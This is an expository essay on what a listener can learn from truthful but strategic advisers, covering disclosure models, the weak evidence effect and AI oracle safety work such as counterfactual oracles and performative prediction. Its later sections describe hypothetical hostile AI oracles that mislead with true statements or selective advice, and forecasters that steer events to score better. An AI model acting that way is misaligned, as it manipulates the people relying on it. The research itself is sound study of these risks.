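The buyer in the earlier example also began by assuming that silence meant average quality, but this was wrong because the good sellers then spoke up. Here, promoters with good news and detractors with bad news both speak up, and their effects on what silence implies cancel out.

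She can't restore the unravelling by being sceptical, because no single assumption about silence is worst for both a promoter and a detractor. If she took silence to mean −2, a promoter would prove any better figure, but a detractor would always stay silent, because silence would already produce the lowest possible estimate. Nearly all the silence would then come from detractors, and the shares they were silent about would be worth 0 on average, so −2 would be too low.

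The adviser's silence is still evidence. If the adviser would prove the figure whenever it was 0, silence raises the chance that the true figure is −2 or 2 from 40 to 50 per cent. Her estimate stays the same, but she has reason to be less sure of it.

### When one aim is more likely

Now suppose there is a 3/4 chance that the adviser is a promoter. If she again started by reading silence as 0, each kind would hide the same figures as before, but more of the silence would come from promoters with bad news. The average hidden figure would be

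[3/4 × (−2 − 1) + 1/4 × (1 + 2)] / [3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2] = −1.5 / 2 = −0.75

Once silence means −0.75, a detractor would rather hide a 0 than prove it. This adds a figure to the detractor's list and brings the average up a little:

[3/4 × (−2 − 1) + 1/4 × (0 + 1 + 2)] / [3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 3] = −1.5 / 2.25 ≈ −0.67

Nobody has a reason to change after that. A promoter still prefers −0.67 to −1, and a detractor still prefers it to 0.

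The same steps work for any probability p that the adviser is a promoter. When p is between 1/2 and 6/7, the expected value given silence is (3 − 6p)/(3 − p), which falls to −1 at p = 6/7. Above 6/7, a promoter does better to prove a −1 than to hide it, so the expected value given silence becomes (2 − 4p)/(4 − 3p). This reaches −2 when p is 1, which is the ordinary unravelling result.

| Chance that the adviser is a promoter | What silence means | Figures a promoter hides | Figures a detractor hides |
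|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |
| 75% | −0.67 | −2, −1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 90% | −1.23 | −2 | −1, 0, 1, 2 |
| 99% | −1.90 | −2 | −1, 0, 1, 2 |
| 100% | −2 | −2 | |

A listener who couldn't put any probability on the adviser's aim could say only that silence means something between −2 and 2, a range like the quiz show contestant's.

The kind of adviser she least expects gains the most from hiding its aims. When three in four advisers are promoters, her estimate averages 0.33 after dealing with a promoter and −1 after dealing with a detractor. Both averages would be 0 if she knew the advisers' aims. The detractor gains more because she mistakes its silence for that of a promoter with bad news.

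### Three models of hidden aims

The third chapter of Gao's 2024 MIT thesis, *Essays on Communication and Signaling*, proves a general version of this result. The sender always has a piece of evidence, which may point anywhere along a bounded, continuous scale. It can show the evidence as it is or withhold it, and the receiver then chooses an action. The sender knows which action it prefers but can't prove this preference or even talk about it. Gao also assumes that the possible biases are strong and run in both directions, so whatever action the receiver plans to take, the sender would want a higher one in some circumstances and a lower one in others.

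Under these assumptions, full disclosure never happens in equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing and the receiver's beliefs are right. Senders sometimes withhold high news and sometimes low news, and the receiver responds to silence with an action between the two extremes. At most one type of sender may reveal everything, the type whose preferences happen to match the action the receiver takes after silence.

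Gao's senders can care about the truth as well as getting their way, which changes what they hide. In one example, a journalist has seen a briefing about how much the government should spend, on a scale from −1 for austerity to 1 for expansion. A reader will decide which policy to support. The journalist wants her choice to follow the facts, but shifted toward austerity or expansion by a bias she can't see. If the journalist says nothing, the reader assumes the briefing's answer was 0.

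Suppose the briefing is perfectly accurate and the journalist wants spending 0.3 higher than the facts justify. If the briefing points to −0.4, he wants her to choose −0.1, so he says nothing and she chooses 0. If it points to −0.8, he wants −0.5, and showing her the briefing gets her closer to that than silence does. He hides news between −0.6 and 0 and publishes anything lower. A reader of journalists like this can take silence to mean there is no big news.

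That changes if the reader reacts much more strongly to news than the journalist thinks she should. If she adjusts her belief three times as far as the evidence warrants, he hides all the news that goes against his lean, and also favourable news above 0.6 because she would overreact to it, so his silence may conceal something large. The share adviser doesn't care whether the listener's beliefs are accurate, and it hides the worst figures first. What a listener should fear from silence therefore depends on both the direction of the speaker's aims and how much the speaker minds her being badly wrong.

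Gao finds that the journalist in the example again discloses everything if the reader knows which way he leans and is less than twice as sensitive to the facts as he is. If the reader is more sensitive than that, knowing the journalist's lean isn't enough for full disclosure.

Wolinsky (2003) presents an earlier model in *Information transmission when the sender's preferences are uncertain*. As Lanzi and Mathis (2007) describe it in *Consulting an Expert with Potentially Conflicting Preferences*, the decision maker doesn't know whether the expert wants her to do as much as possible of something or as little as possible. The main difference from Gao's model is that the expert can suppress favourable evidence but can't exaggerate it, so he can prove that the case is at least as good as he says, but not that it is no better. Wolinsky found a single equilibrium outcome, which combines what would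 happen if she knew he wanted more with what would happen if she knew he wanted less.

The share example shows how this works. A known promoter would prove everything, and a known detractor would prove nothing. Suppose the two are equally likely, and the listener treats anything short of proof that the figure is at least 0 as silence. A detractor never offers such proof, whatever the figure is. A promoter offers it unless the figure is −2 or −1. Silence therefore means

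[1/2 × (−2 − 1) + 1/2 × 0] / [1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 5] = −1.5 / 3.5 ≈ −0.43

When proof was available both ways, the two kinds of bad news cancelled out and silence meant 0. Here silence is bad news even though the aims are equally likely, because the detractor's silence carries no information about the figure. The detractor has the same role as the sellers in Dye's model who didn't know what they were selling.

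Lanzi and Mathis apply this one-way proof to an adviser whose preferences the decision maker knows. The adviser and the decision maker both want a project to go ahead if the evidence is good enough, but they disagree about how good it has to be. If he is keener than she is, she can insist on proof and learn everything. If he is less keen, he can hide favourable evidence, and she may learn nothing useful because she cannot make him prove that there isn't any. In the equilibria where she does learn something and better evidence never makes the project less likely, he nearly always gets the decision he wanted. Knowing an adviser's aims therefore helps the decision maker only if he can prove what she needs to know.

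Einhorn (2007), in *Voluntary disclosure under uncertainty about the reporting objective*, studies this problem in companies that choose what to publish, where investors are unsure what managers want their disclosures to achieve. Managers usually want a high share price, but a manager about to receive options priced at the current share price would gain from a low one. Investors who see no announcement can't tell which kind of manager they are dealing with, so the company can withhold information without investors assuming it is the worst possible news.

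### Bringing the aim into the open

If hidden aims make an adviser's silence harder to interpret, a regulator might force advisers to declare them. Ferri, Zheng and Zou (2017) studied a similar policy in *Uncertainty in Managers’ Reporting Objectives and Investors’ Response to Earnings Reports*. In 2006, new rules made American companies disclose more about how they paid their executives, which told investors more about what the managers stood to gain. The rules reached companies at different times, so the researchers could compare those already affected with those not yet affected. Share prices became more responsive to reported earnings at the affected firms, mainly those reporting a profit. This is evidence that people learn more from a statement when they know what the speaker wants. But managers can shade earnings figures, so the study doesn't test silence from someone who can't lie.

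Declaring an adviser's aim may help the listener less when the adviser might also be ignorant. In *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022), the decision maker knows neither the expert's bias nor whether he is informed. A solar panel salesman, for instance, may or may not know the details of the government subsidies. Suppose half of the share advisers know nothing, and three in four of the rest are promoters. After silence, the listener's estimate is then only about −0.21. It falls to −0.43 if she learns that this adviser is a promoter, but a promoter with a figure of −2 or −1 can still hide it by staying silent, because she can't tell him from an ignorant adviser. She also couldn't tell him from a silent oracle that knows the answer but doesn't care what she believes.

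Onuchic (2025), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, studies an adviser who sells several kinds of object. The buyer doesn't know what an object is worth or how much the adviser earns by selling it. The adviser wants to make sales, preferably of the objects that pay her most. Onuchic finds that forcing her to reveal her motives can lead her to disclose either more or less about an object's value. The effect depends on whether each further improvement in the buyer's opinion adds more or less to the chance of a sale than the last.

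### A liar whose aim is known

Historians often have the opposite problem, because they know what the author of a royal inscription wanted and that he was willing to lie. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) formalises a rule for reading such texts from the biblical historian Baruch Halpern (not the Halpern of the muddy children proof).

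The rule is named after an Assyrian king whose annals describe burning a grain field as conquering all the land beyond it. Halpern advises readers to ask what is the least the king could have done and still made the claim. "I conquered Egypt" might mean that he raided a border post in Sinai. It wouldn't mean that he stayed at home, because the original audience knew enough to reject an invented campaign. Reading the story of King David this way, Halpern concluded that David was probably innocent of only one murder in the books of Samuel, the one that the text's own defence of him discusses as an accusation.

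In the formal version, the listener has a list of what the speaker might claim in each possible state of the world. When she hears a claim, she works out all the states in which the speaker might have made it. She would reason the same way with a truthful speaker, but here the claim may be false.

In the share example, she can learn much more from a known promoter who lies than from a truthful adviser who is equally likely to be a promoter or a detractor. Suppose the known promoter always overstates the figure by one dollar, but can't go above 2. A report of 1 then means the figure is 0, a report of 0 means −1, and a report of −1 means −2. Only a report of 2 leaves any doubt, since the figure could be 1 or 2. If she estimates 1.5 in that case, her average squared error over all reports is 0.1, compared with 1 for the truthful adviser and 2 with no adviser.

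The result depends on the limit on how far he can lie. A promoter who could claim anything would always claim 2, so she would learn nothing from him. The result also depends on her knowing his aim. If he might instead be a detractor who understates by a dollar, "one" could mean either 0 or 2.

Conradie and colleagues build on models by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein in which everybody knows the speaker's goal, but they also want to cover long exchanges in which he conceals it. They point out that a speaker can then give the listener a false idea of how he lies. A stage magician does this when he lets the audience think they have spotted how he is cheating, while the real trick happens elsewhere.

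### Favourable evidence that counts against its side

Even when an adviser speaks, a listener can learn from what it leaves out. If a prosecutor's only evidence is one witness's circumstantial testimony, a juror may think the defendant more likely to be innocent after hearing it. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) tested whether it occurs because listeners think about the speaker's motives.

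In one game, a judge has to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, is more or less than five inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each may show her one. One contestant wins if she decides on "longer" and the other if she decides on "shorter", and she knows which contestant wants which answer. The contestants can only show real sticks, so neither can lie.

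The researchers recruited 804 people online and kept the 723 who finished the task and passed the attention checks. Each participant first saw an example set of sticks, measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, and said which one each contestant would choose to show. They then played the judge, saw one stick and moved a slider to report what they believed. In the weak evidence condition, either the "longer" contestant showed a six-inch stick or the "shorter" contestant showed a four-inch one.

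About two thirds of the participants, 485 people, expected a contestant to show the strongest evidence available first. After weak evidence, their average belief was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favour the contestant's side. The other 238 didn't expect the strongest evidence first, and their average was 50.1. So the same true evidence backfired with people who expected the contestant's strongest evidence, and had almost no effect on the others.

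Even the suspicious participants may not have been suspicious enough. Suppose each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from one to nine. A judge who assumed that a six-inch stick had been picked at random would put the chance that the five sticks average more than five inches at about 54 per cent. But if the "longer" contestant always shows his longest stick, none of the other four can be longer than six inches, and the chance is below 3 per cent.

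The experiment measured people's expectations about the speaker but did not manipulate them, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in some other way, such as how hard they were trying. Their model of a listener who reasons about motives fitted the answers better than models that ignore the speaker, but the margin was small compared with the uncertainty in the measure.

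The judge may not know whether the contestant she is facing wants "longer" or "shorter". If he wants "shorter", a six-inch stick would be his shortest, so the average would certainly be over five. But a six-inch stick is about six times as likely to be the longest of five as the shortest, so it suggests that he wants "longer", and the chance that the average is over five is only about 17 per cent. A listener can sometimes work out a speaker's aim from the evidence the speaker picks, particularly when the speaker has to present some.

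A speaker who knows this has a reason to pick differently. Barnett and colleagues note that when a listener is unsure of a speaker's agenda, the speaker may avoid his strongest evidence to seem neutral. Some participants who expected a weaker stick may have had this in mind.

### Advice is neither true nor false

So far, the adviser has been reporting facts. Suppose instead that an oracle which never says anything false watches a chess game and tells one player, "Move the bishop." This is a recommendation, which can't be true or false, so the oracle could recommend the worst move on the board without saying anything false.

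A player who hears "the bishop is safe on that square" learns at least that the bishop is safe there. "Move the bishop" makes no factual claim, so its value as evidence depends entirely on its likelihood ratio, which depends on what the oracle wants.

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues proposed an experiment on this problem in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020). A player gets advice from a program that is much better at chess than she is. It may be friendly and aim to help her win, or hostile and aim to make her lose. She knows the odds of each but not which one she has. Given those odds, she would do better to ignore all the advice than to follow all of it. The experiment would test whether she can do better still by following some of it. The programs would learn their strategies by playing many games against one another, with another program standing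 in for the player at first. Miller and colleagues don't require the programs to be honest, but honesty would make no difference if they may only name moves.

They begin with a simpler game, in which one of N doors hides a prize and the player may open one. The oracle knows where the prize is, but she does not. If she follows its suggestion, she wins whenever it is friendly, and if she ignores it, she wins one time in N. So she should follow it whenever the chance that it is friendly exceeds 1/N. With a hundred doors, she should follow even an oracle that is 98 per cent likely to be hostile, because a hostile oracle can only lower her chance of winning from 1 per cent to zero.

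Below that threshold, she can't rely on avoiding the door the oracle names, because a hostile oracle may expect her to do so. With two doors and a one in four chance that the oracle is friendly, avoiding the named door would win three times in four if a hostile oracle always named the empty door. But a hostile oracle that expected this would name the prize door one time in three. The named door would then hide the prize exactly half the time, so the advice would be worthless whether she followed it or did the opposite.

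A chess player in a nearly lost position, like someone facing a hundred doors, has little to lose by following advice. Suppose a friendly oracle's advice would give her an even chance of winning, and a hostile one's would make her lose for certain. If she has a 2 per cent chance on her own, she should follow the advice whenever the oracle is more than 4 per cent likely to be friendly. If she has a 40 per cent chance on her own, the oracle must be more than 80 per cent likely to be friendly. Miller and colleagues regard nearly lost positions as uninformative for their purposes, and suggest recording how well the player thinks she is doing so that researchers can exclude them.

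The oracle's earlier advice can also show whether it is friendly or hostile, if a hostile oracle would lose enough by giving good advice. In another of their games, one door hides a great prize, one hides a small prize, and the others hide nothing. The player opens two doors in turn, and the oracle makes a suggestion before each. A friendly oracle directs her to the great prize first. A hostile one won't, because nothing it could gain on the second door would make up for giving her the great prize. So if the first suggestion leads her to the great prize, she can trust the second, as long as a friendly oracle wasn't too unlikely to begin with.

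Suppose another door hides a trap that does far more harm than the great prize does good, but goes off only if she opens that door second. A hostile oracle would gladly give her the great prize if that persuaded her to trust its second suggestion, so the prize no longer proves that the oracle is friendly. Ignoring every second suggestion isn't a stable answer. If a hostile oracle expected her to do that, it would have no reason to give her the prize. Only friendly oracles would then give it, so the second suggestion would be worth trusting again. The patient deceiver had the same motive for telling small truths before a large lie, but an oracle that only gives advice can lead her into the trap without ever lying.

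The player has more protection when she can judge the advice herself. Miller and colleagues imagine someone choosing inputs to a mathematical function to get the highest possible output. If she can easily calculate the output, a hostile oracle can only waste a little of her time. If she can calculate it only for some inputs, a friendly oracle would probably look for the best of those. In chess, a friendly oracle might have to pass over a stronger move for one whose merits she can see, because perfect play sometimes looks bizarre to humans. A hostile oracle needs moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later, so it has to understand how people misjudge positions. It also takes a risk when it recommends strong moves to win her confidence, since she may reach a position she can win without further help.

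She could also ask for reasons. The oracle's reasons are assertions too, so they must be true, but it can choose misleading ones. It might say, "If your opponent takes the bishop, you win his queen." This can be true even when the opponent has a better reply that wins the game for him.

She is safer turning the advice into a question she chooses, such as "If I move the bishop there, can my opponent force a win?" She can rely on a truthful oracle's "no" even if the oracle wants her to lose. If it declines to answer, she again has to interpret the silence of an adviser whose aims she doesn't know.

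## A forecast that comes true because it was announced

An oracle's answer to a question about the future sometimes changes what happens, whereas telling a chess player whether her opponent can force a win doesn't change whether the opponent can.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how hard everyone works and how much money comes in. Announcing 10 per cent would make the chance of success 10 per cent, and announcing 90 per cent would make it 90 per cent. A forecast of 80 per cent would also be correct, though only precariously.

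A probability forecast counts as true here if it gives the correct chance given everything the oracle knows, including that it has announced the forecast. A truthful oracle can then give the founder any of these three answers, and its choice determines her prospects. Unlike the facts the quiz host picked from, which were true whatever he said, each of the founder's forecasts is true only if the oracle announces it.

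Write R(p) for the chance of success after the oracle announces p. A forecast is self-consistent if

R(p) = P(success | what is known, and the oracle announces p) = p

### Why a self-consistent forecast usually exists

Some economists once doubted that any public forecast about society could meet this condition. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954, and Herbert Simon made the same argument as they did that year about election forecasts, which may attract voters to the leader or the underdog.

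Their argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast along the bottom, from 0 to 1, and the chance that results from announcing it up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve for R starts on the left edge, where it can't be below the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, where it can't be above it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent.

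Suppose the chance of a crowd on the south road is 80 per cent if the oracle forecasts a chance of zero, and falls by six points for every ten points the oracle adds to its forecast. If p is the forecast, the resulting chance is R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. The two are equal only at 50 per cent, so that is the only forecast the oracle can truthfully announce.

But suppose every traveller takes the south road if the forecast chance of a crowd is 50 per cent or less, and nobody takes it otherwise. Any forecast up to 50 per cent makes a crowd certain, and any higher one leaves the road empty. No percentage would be accurate once announced, so a truthful oracle has to say something vaguer or keep quiet. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who thought people's reactions would rarely be smooth enough for the 1954 result to apply.

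Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removes the need for smoothness by letting the forecaster randomise, and shows that it can then find accurate forecasts efficiently. On the south road, the forecaster could toss a coin each day to decide whether to announce 49 or 51 per cent. The road would be crowded on half the days, which matches the average forecast. But accuracy here means passing a chosen set of statistical tests, and this forecaster passes only tests too coarse to distinguish 49 from 51. A traveller who heard "49 per cent" and knew how the others behaved could be certain of a crowd.

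The argument from the square shows that the curve meets the diagonal at least once, but it may meet it more than once. The founder's curve meets it at 10, 80 and 90 per cent. There can't be more than one meeting point if people react against the forecast, as they did on the south road, or if the chance always moves by less than the forecast does, so the oracle has a choice only where people's reactions reinforce the forecast strongly enough.

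### What the founder can conclude

If the founder hears "10 per cent" from a truthful oracle, her chance of success is 10 per cent, whatever the oracle wanted. But she can learn little from the forecast about how good her business was before the oracle spoke. In Heitzig's detailed version of the example, her chance would have been 40 per cent if the oracle had declined to answer.

To infer more, she needs to know how the oracle chooses among self-consistent forecasts. Suppose she thinks her startup is equally likely to be one of three kinds. One has a 10 per cent chance whatever anybody forecasts, another has a 90 per cent chance whatever anybody forecasts, and the third can go either way, as in Heitzig's example. If the oracle gives the lower figure whenever it has a choice, then after hearing "10 per cent" she should think the first and third kinds equally likely. Averaged over those two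 kinds, her chance would have been 25 per cent if the oracle had kept quiet. If the oracle instead gives the higher figure whenever it has a choice, her startup must be of the first kind, and her chance would have been 10 per cent even if the oracle had kept quiet.

The forecast also accounts for her reaction to it. If hearing "10 per cent" makes her give up, that is partly why 10 per cent is correct, so she can't tell from the forecast what would happen if she carried on.

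Checking the oracle's record wouldn't reveal its influence. One in ten of the founders who heard "10 per cent" would have succeeded, and nine in ten of those who heard "90 per cent". As Perdomo points out, anyone looking at such data might think the forecaster had no effect on events and was just very good at predicting them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such forecasts to echo chambers, because the data that follow never contradict them. To measure the oracle's influence, the founder would have to compare similar startups that got different forecasts, or none.

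### The five-dollar prediction

*My Fundamental Question About Omega* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a prediction announced to a single listener. Omega, a perfect predictor that never lies, tells her it has predicted that she will give it five dollars. The post concludes that she will pay, since otherwise Omega wouldn't have made the prediction. Omega may have to give her a reason to pay, such as ten dollars in return, but its prediction will have taken that into account.

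In the comments, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that how she reacts to a prediction determines which prediction she will hear. He doesn't tell strangers that he is truthful and predict that they will give him five dollars, because they would refuse. If people did pay, he might well make that prediction.

Which predictions Omega can truthfully make depends on the listener's policy.

| Her policy | "You will give me $5" | "You will not give me $5" |
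|---|---|---|
| Pays only if told she will | True if said | True if said |
| Never pays | False | True |
| Always pays | True | False |
| Does the opposite of what she hears | False | False |

Only the first policy gives Omega a choice, which it can use to collect five dollars. Under the last policy, Omega can't truthfully make either prediction.

Anyone who hears Omega say "you will give me $5" can be certain that she will pay. Omega doesn't need any power over her, because it can make the prediction only to people who would pay after hearing it. When she hears the prediction, she learns that she is one of them.

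She could protect herself by refusing every time, since she would then never hear the forecast. The founder can't do this alone, because the forecast comes true through her investors' decisions. If they all decided how much to invest without considering the forecast, the oracle would have only one true answer to give, but they would also be ignoring an adviser that knows more than they do.

### Answering as if nobody would read it

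*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes the counterfactual oracle, a design to stop an AI system from choosing its answers for their effects. After the system has written a forecast, a random event occasionally hides it from everyone. An automatic process later compares the hidden forecast with what happened and rewards the system for accuracy. The rest of the time, the system gets no reward, and its operators switch it off before they read the forecast. The system can earn a reward only when nobody reads its forecast, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read it.

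They trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the forecast, a company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the correct counterfactual forecast is 6, but if people read that forecast, the company makes 7.8. The self-consistent forecast is 10.5, because 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read its forecasts, but not when people did.

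This reward scheme constrains only a system that pursues the reward. But if the founder already knows her oracle is truthful, she can instead ask, "What would my chance of success be if nobody ever read your answer?" In Heitzig's example, the only true answer is 40 per cent, so the oracle can't choose between 10 and 90.

Heitzig objects that this answer assumes nobody will read it, which is false once the founder does. If her investors react to 40 per cent as they would to an ordinary forecast, her chance falls to 31 per cent, and an investor who bets as if it were still 40 per cent will be too optimistic.

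A defender of counterfactual oracles could reply that the answer is still true of the situation it describes, and that this may be what the founder wants to know. She can use it to judge her business apart from the excitement or gloom that a forecast would cause, which a self-consistent forecast doesn't let her do. If she knows how readers react, she can also work out the effect of the announcement herself, as anyone who knew the rule in the experiment could get from 6 to 7.8. But the corrected figure holds only if she keeps it private. If she publishes 31 per cent, her chance falls to 23 per cent, and if she keeps publishing corrections, it ends up at 10 per cent.

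So the counterfactual answer suits a founder deciding whether her idea is good, but Heitzig's objection is stronger for an investor who wants to know what will happen now that everybody has read the forecast.

Counterfactual oracles also have practical difficulties. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that if someone asks whether a medical treatment will work and the answer stays hidden, researchers must test the treatment to get a result for scoring the answer. They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer has been hidden, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, doubt that operators who wanted an answer would resist asking again.

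Rubi and Johannes also describe two AI companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but that people will read the other's. In the experiment with company profits, each oracle's forecast for the company that would have made 6 would have to be 4.2 plus 60 per cent of the other's forecast. Both would therefore have to say 10.5, the self-consistent forecast that the design was meant to avoid. If asked about the startup, the oracles could both say 10 per cent or both say 90 per cent.

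Rubi and Johannes consider asking the oracle what would happen in a world where nobody could build an oracle, but that world might be too different from this one for the answer to be useful. They also suggest imagining that a much simpler oracle with fixed answers replaces the real one. The forecast would then describe a world close to this one, although somebody would have to choose the simple oracle.

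The founder could instead ask about something the oracle's answer can't affect, such as whether a rival has already applied for a patent on her idea. If people will read the oracle's answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had said nothing. They think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by predicting it.

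### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule rewards a forecaster based on its forecast and what then happened. The rule is proper if the forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if any other report has a lower expected score. The theory normally assumes that forecasts don't change events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly.

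A proper scoring rule can reward a false forecast if the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose the chance that a new product sells out is 30 per cent plus half the probability the forecaster announces. The forecaster's penalty is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome (1 if the product sells out, 0 if it doesn't).

| Forecast | Chance after the announcement | Average penalty |
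|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.26 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only self-consistent forecast is 60 per cent. But the forecaster does best by announcing 100 per cent, because this makes the result easier to predict, which lowers its penalty by more than the 20-point error raises it. A forecaster can reduce its penalty in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, where it improves its predictions of the world as it is, and steering, where it moves the world towards something easier to predict.

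Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem for some pattern of reactions, even when there is exactly one self-consistent forecast. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, a forecast strictly between 0 and 100 per cent is almost never both self-consistent and the best choice for the forecaster.

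For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like, provided they know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But such a rule rewards accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and only a few cents near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast will be as close to the truth as desired. Chan (2022) had earlier found a simple class of rules that avoids manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts, described in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*.

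A truthful oracle couldn't say that the product was certain to sell out, however well that forecast would score, but its reward could still influence which true forecast it chose. When a forecast p is correct, the average penalty in the table is p(1 − p), so the founder's oracle would expect a penalty of 0.16 for saying 80 per cent and 0.09 for saying either 10 or 90. It would avoid 80 but have no reason to prefer her success to her failure.

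Oesterheld and colleagues give a higher-stakes example in which a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether savers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. The self-consistent forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The penalty is again 0.09 at both 10 and 90 per cent, so this truthful and accurate system would be indifferent between the bank probably surviving and probably collapsing.

Their alternative is to judge each forecast against fixed circumstances, so that the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. For example, it could repeatedly predict the chance that its previous forecast produced. For the product launch, starting from zero, it would say 30 per cent, then 45, then 52.5, and approach 60. In Heitzig's example, the same procedure leads to 10 per cent from any starting point below 80 and to 90 per cent from any above it. Whoever sets the starting point decides which of these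 forecasts the founder gets, even though the forecaster isn't pursuing a goal when it settles on one.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also want a forecaster with no stake in the result. They distinguish predicting the effects of one's answers from choosing answers for their effects, and propose training an AI predictor on fixed data so that the consequences of its answers never count as a reward. Something must still choose which self-consistent forecast to release. According to Heitzig, they leave this choice to separate software that follows written, auditable criteria, including a preference for the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm. For the bank, that would presumably be the forecast of 10 per cent. The people who define harm would then be making the choice, but others could at least inspect it.

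### Answering with a range

Heitzig wants to leave the oracle no choice, so he has it answer with a set of probabilities selected by a rule that allows only one set. If the rule required only that the true chance fall inside the set after the oracle announces it, the oracle could still choose among a set containing only 10 per cent, one containing only 90 per cent, and the range from 0 to 100, which would always pass.

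He therefore considers what readers might do with the answer. Someone who hears "between 40 and 60 per cent" may settle on part of that range and act as if it were the whole answer. Let f(D) be the chance of success if readers act on the set D, and let f(∅) be the chance if the oracle gives no answer. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(D) : D ⊆ C }

So C contains exactly the chances that could result if readers acted on all of it, on any part of it or on nothing. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that at least one such set exists, and that one is contained in all the others. The oracle has to announce that smallest set.

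The answer is easy to calculate if it must be an interval, reactions have no jumps, and a higher forecast never lowers the chance of the event. A range also must not provoke a more extreme reaction than the individual figures in it would. The oracle starts with the chance if it gave no answer, works out what the chance would be if it announced that figure, then what it would be if it announced the result, and so on. The answer runs from the starting figure to the one this process approaches.

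Suppose the product in the table would have a 40 per cent chance of selling out without a forecast. Announcing 40 would raise the chance to 50, announcing 50 would raise it to 55, and continuing to announce each new figure would bring it closer to 60. The oracle therefore answers "between 40 and 60 per cent". This answer is correct whether or not readers act on it, because the chance will be between 50 and 60 if they act on any figure in that range and 40 if they ignore it.

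With Heitzig's figures for the startup and the same assumptions, the sequence is 40, 31, 23, 17 and so on down to 10, so the founder hears "between 10 and 40 per cent". One end of this interval is the counterfactual answer and the other is a self-consistent forecast, but she can't tell which is which from the interval alone.

The assumptions may fail. In Heitzig's own calculation, the ambiguity of a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls her chance back towards 40 per cent. The smallest set then has gaps and still leaves out 80 and 90. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed rule, which requires the answer to include every self-consistent forecast and gives the range from 10 to 90 per cent. If the oracle announces that range, the founder's chance is about 41 per cent, close to what it would have been without an answer. Neither rule leaves the oracle any discretion, but somebody has to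 choose between them beforehand, and Heitzig leaves open which is better.

Removing the oracle's choice can also leave the founder worse off. An oracle that wished her well could have said "90 per cent" and been right. The interval from 10 to 40 excludes that figure because the calculation starts at 40 and never goes above 80. If her investors act on this interval, her chance will be at most 31 per cent, which is worse than if the oracle had said nothing. So an oracle that is free to keep quiet can still choose whether to harm her.

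## An honest letter whose truth depends on what its reader does

The founder's investors made the oracle's forecast come true by acting on it. A true statement can also be partly about what its reader will do, even though her actions won't change the fact she is worried about.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty knows whether the rumour is true and how she would respond to a letter. It writes to her if and only if exactly one of these is true: her house has termites, or she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter. The letter explains all this. Should she pay?

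Decision theorists call the problem XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "one or the other, but not both". It isn't blackmail in the ordinary sense, because the predictor didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening to do anything.

Suppose the chance of termites is 1 per cent and the predictor makes no mistakes. The letter may or may not come, and the house may or may not have termites, which makes four combinations. Her policy determines which two are possible.

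| | She pays if she gets the letter | She refuses if she gets the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Termites (1%) | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites (99%) | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses nothing |
| Average cost | $10,990 | $10,000 |

The formula Levinstein and Soares use would put the cost of paying at $11,000, because it includes her $1,000 payment whether or not the letter comes. Refusing is cheaper by either calculation.

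### What the letter proves

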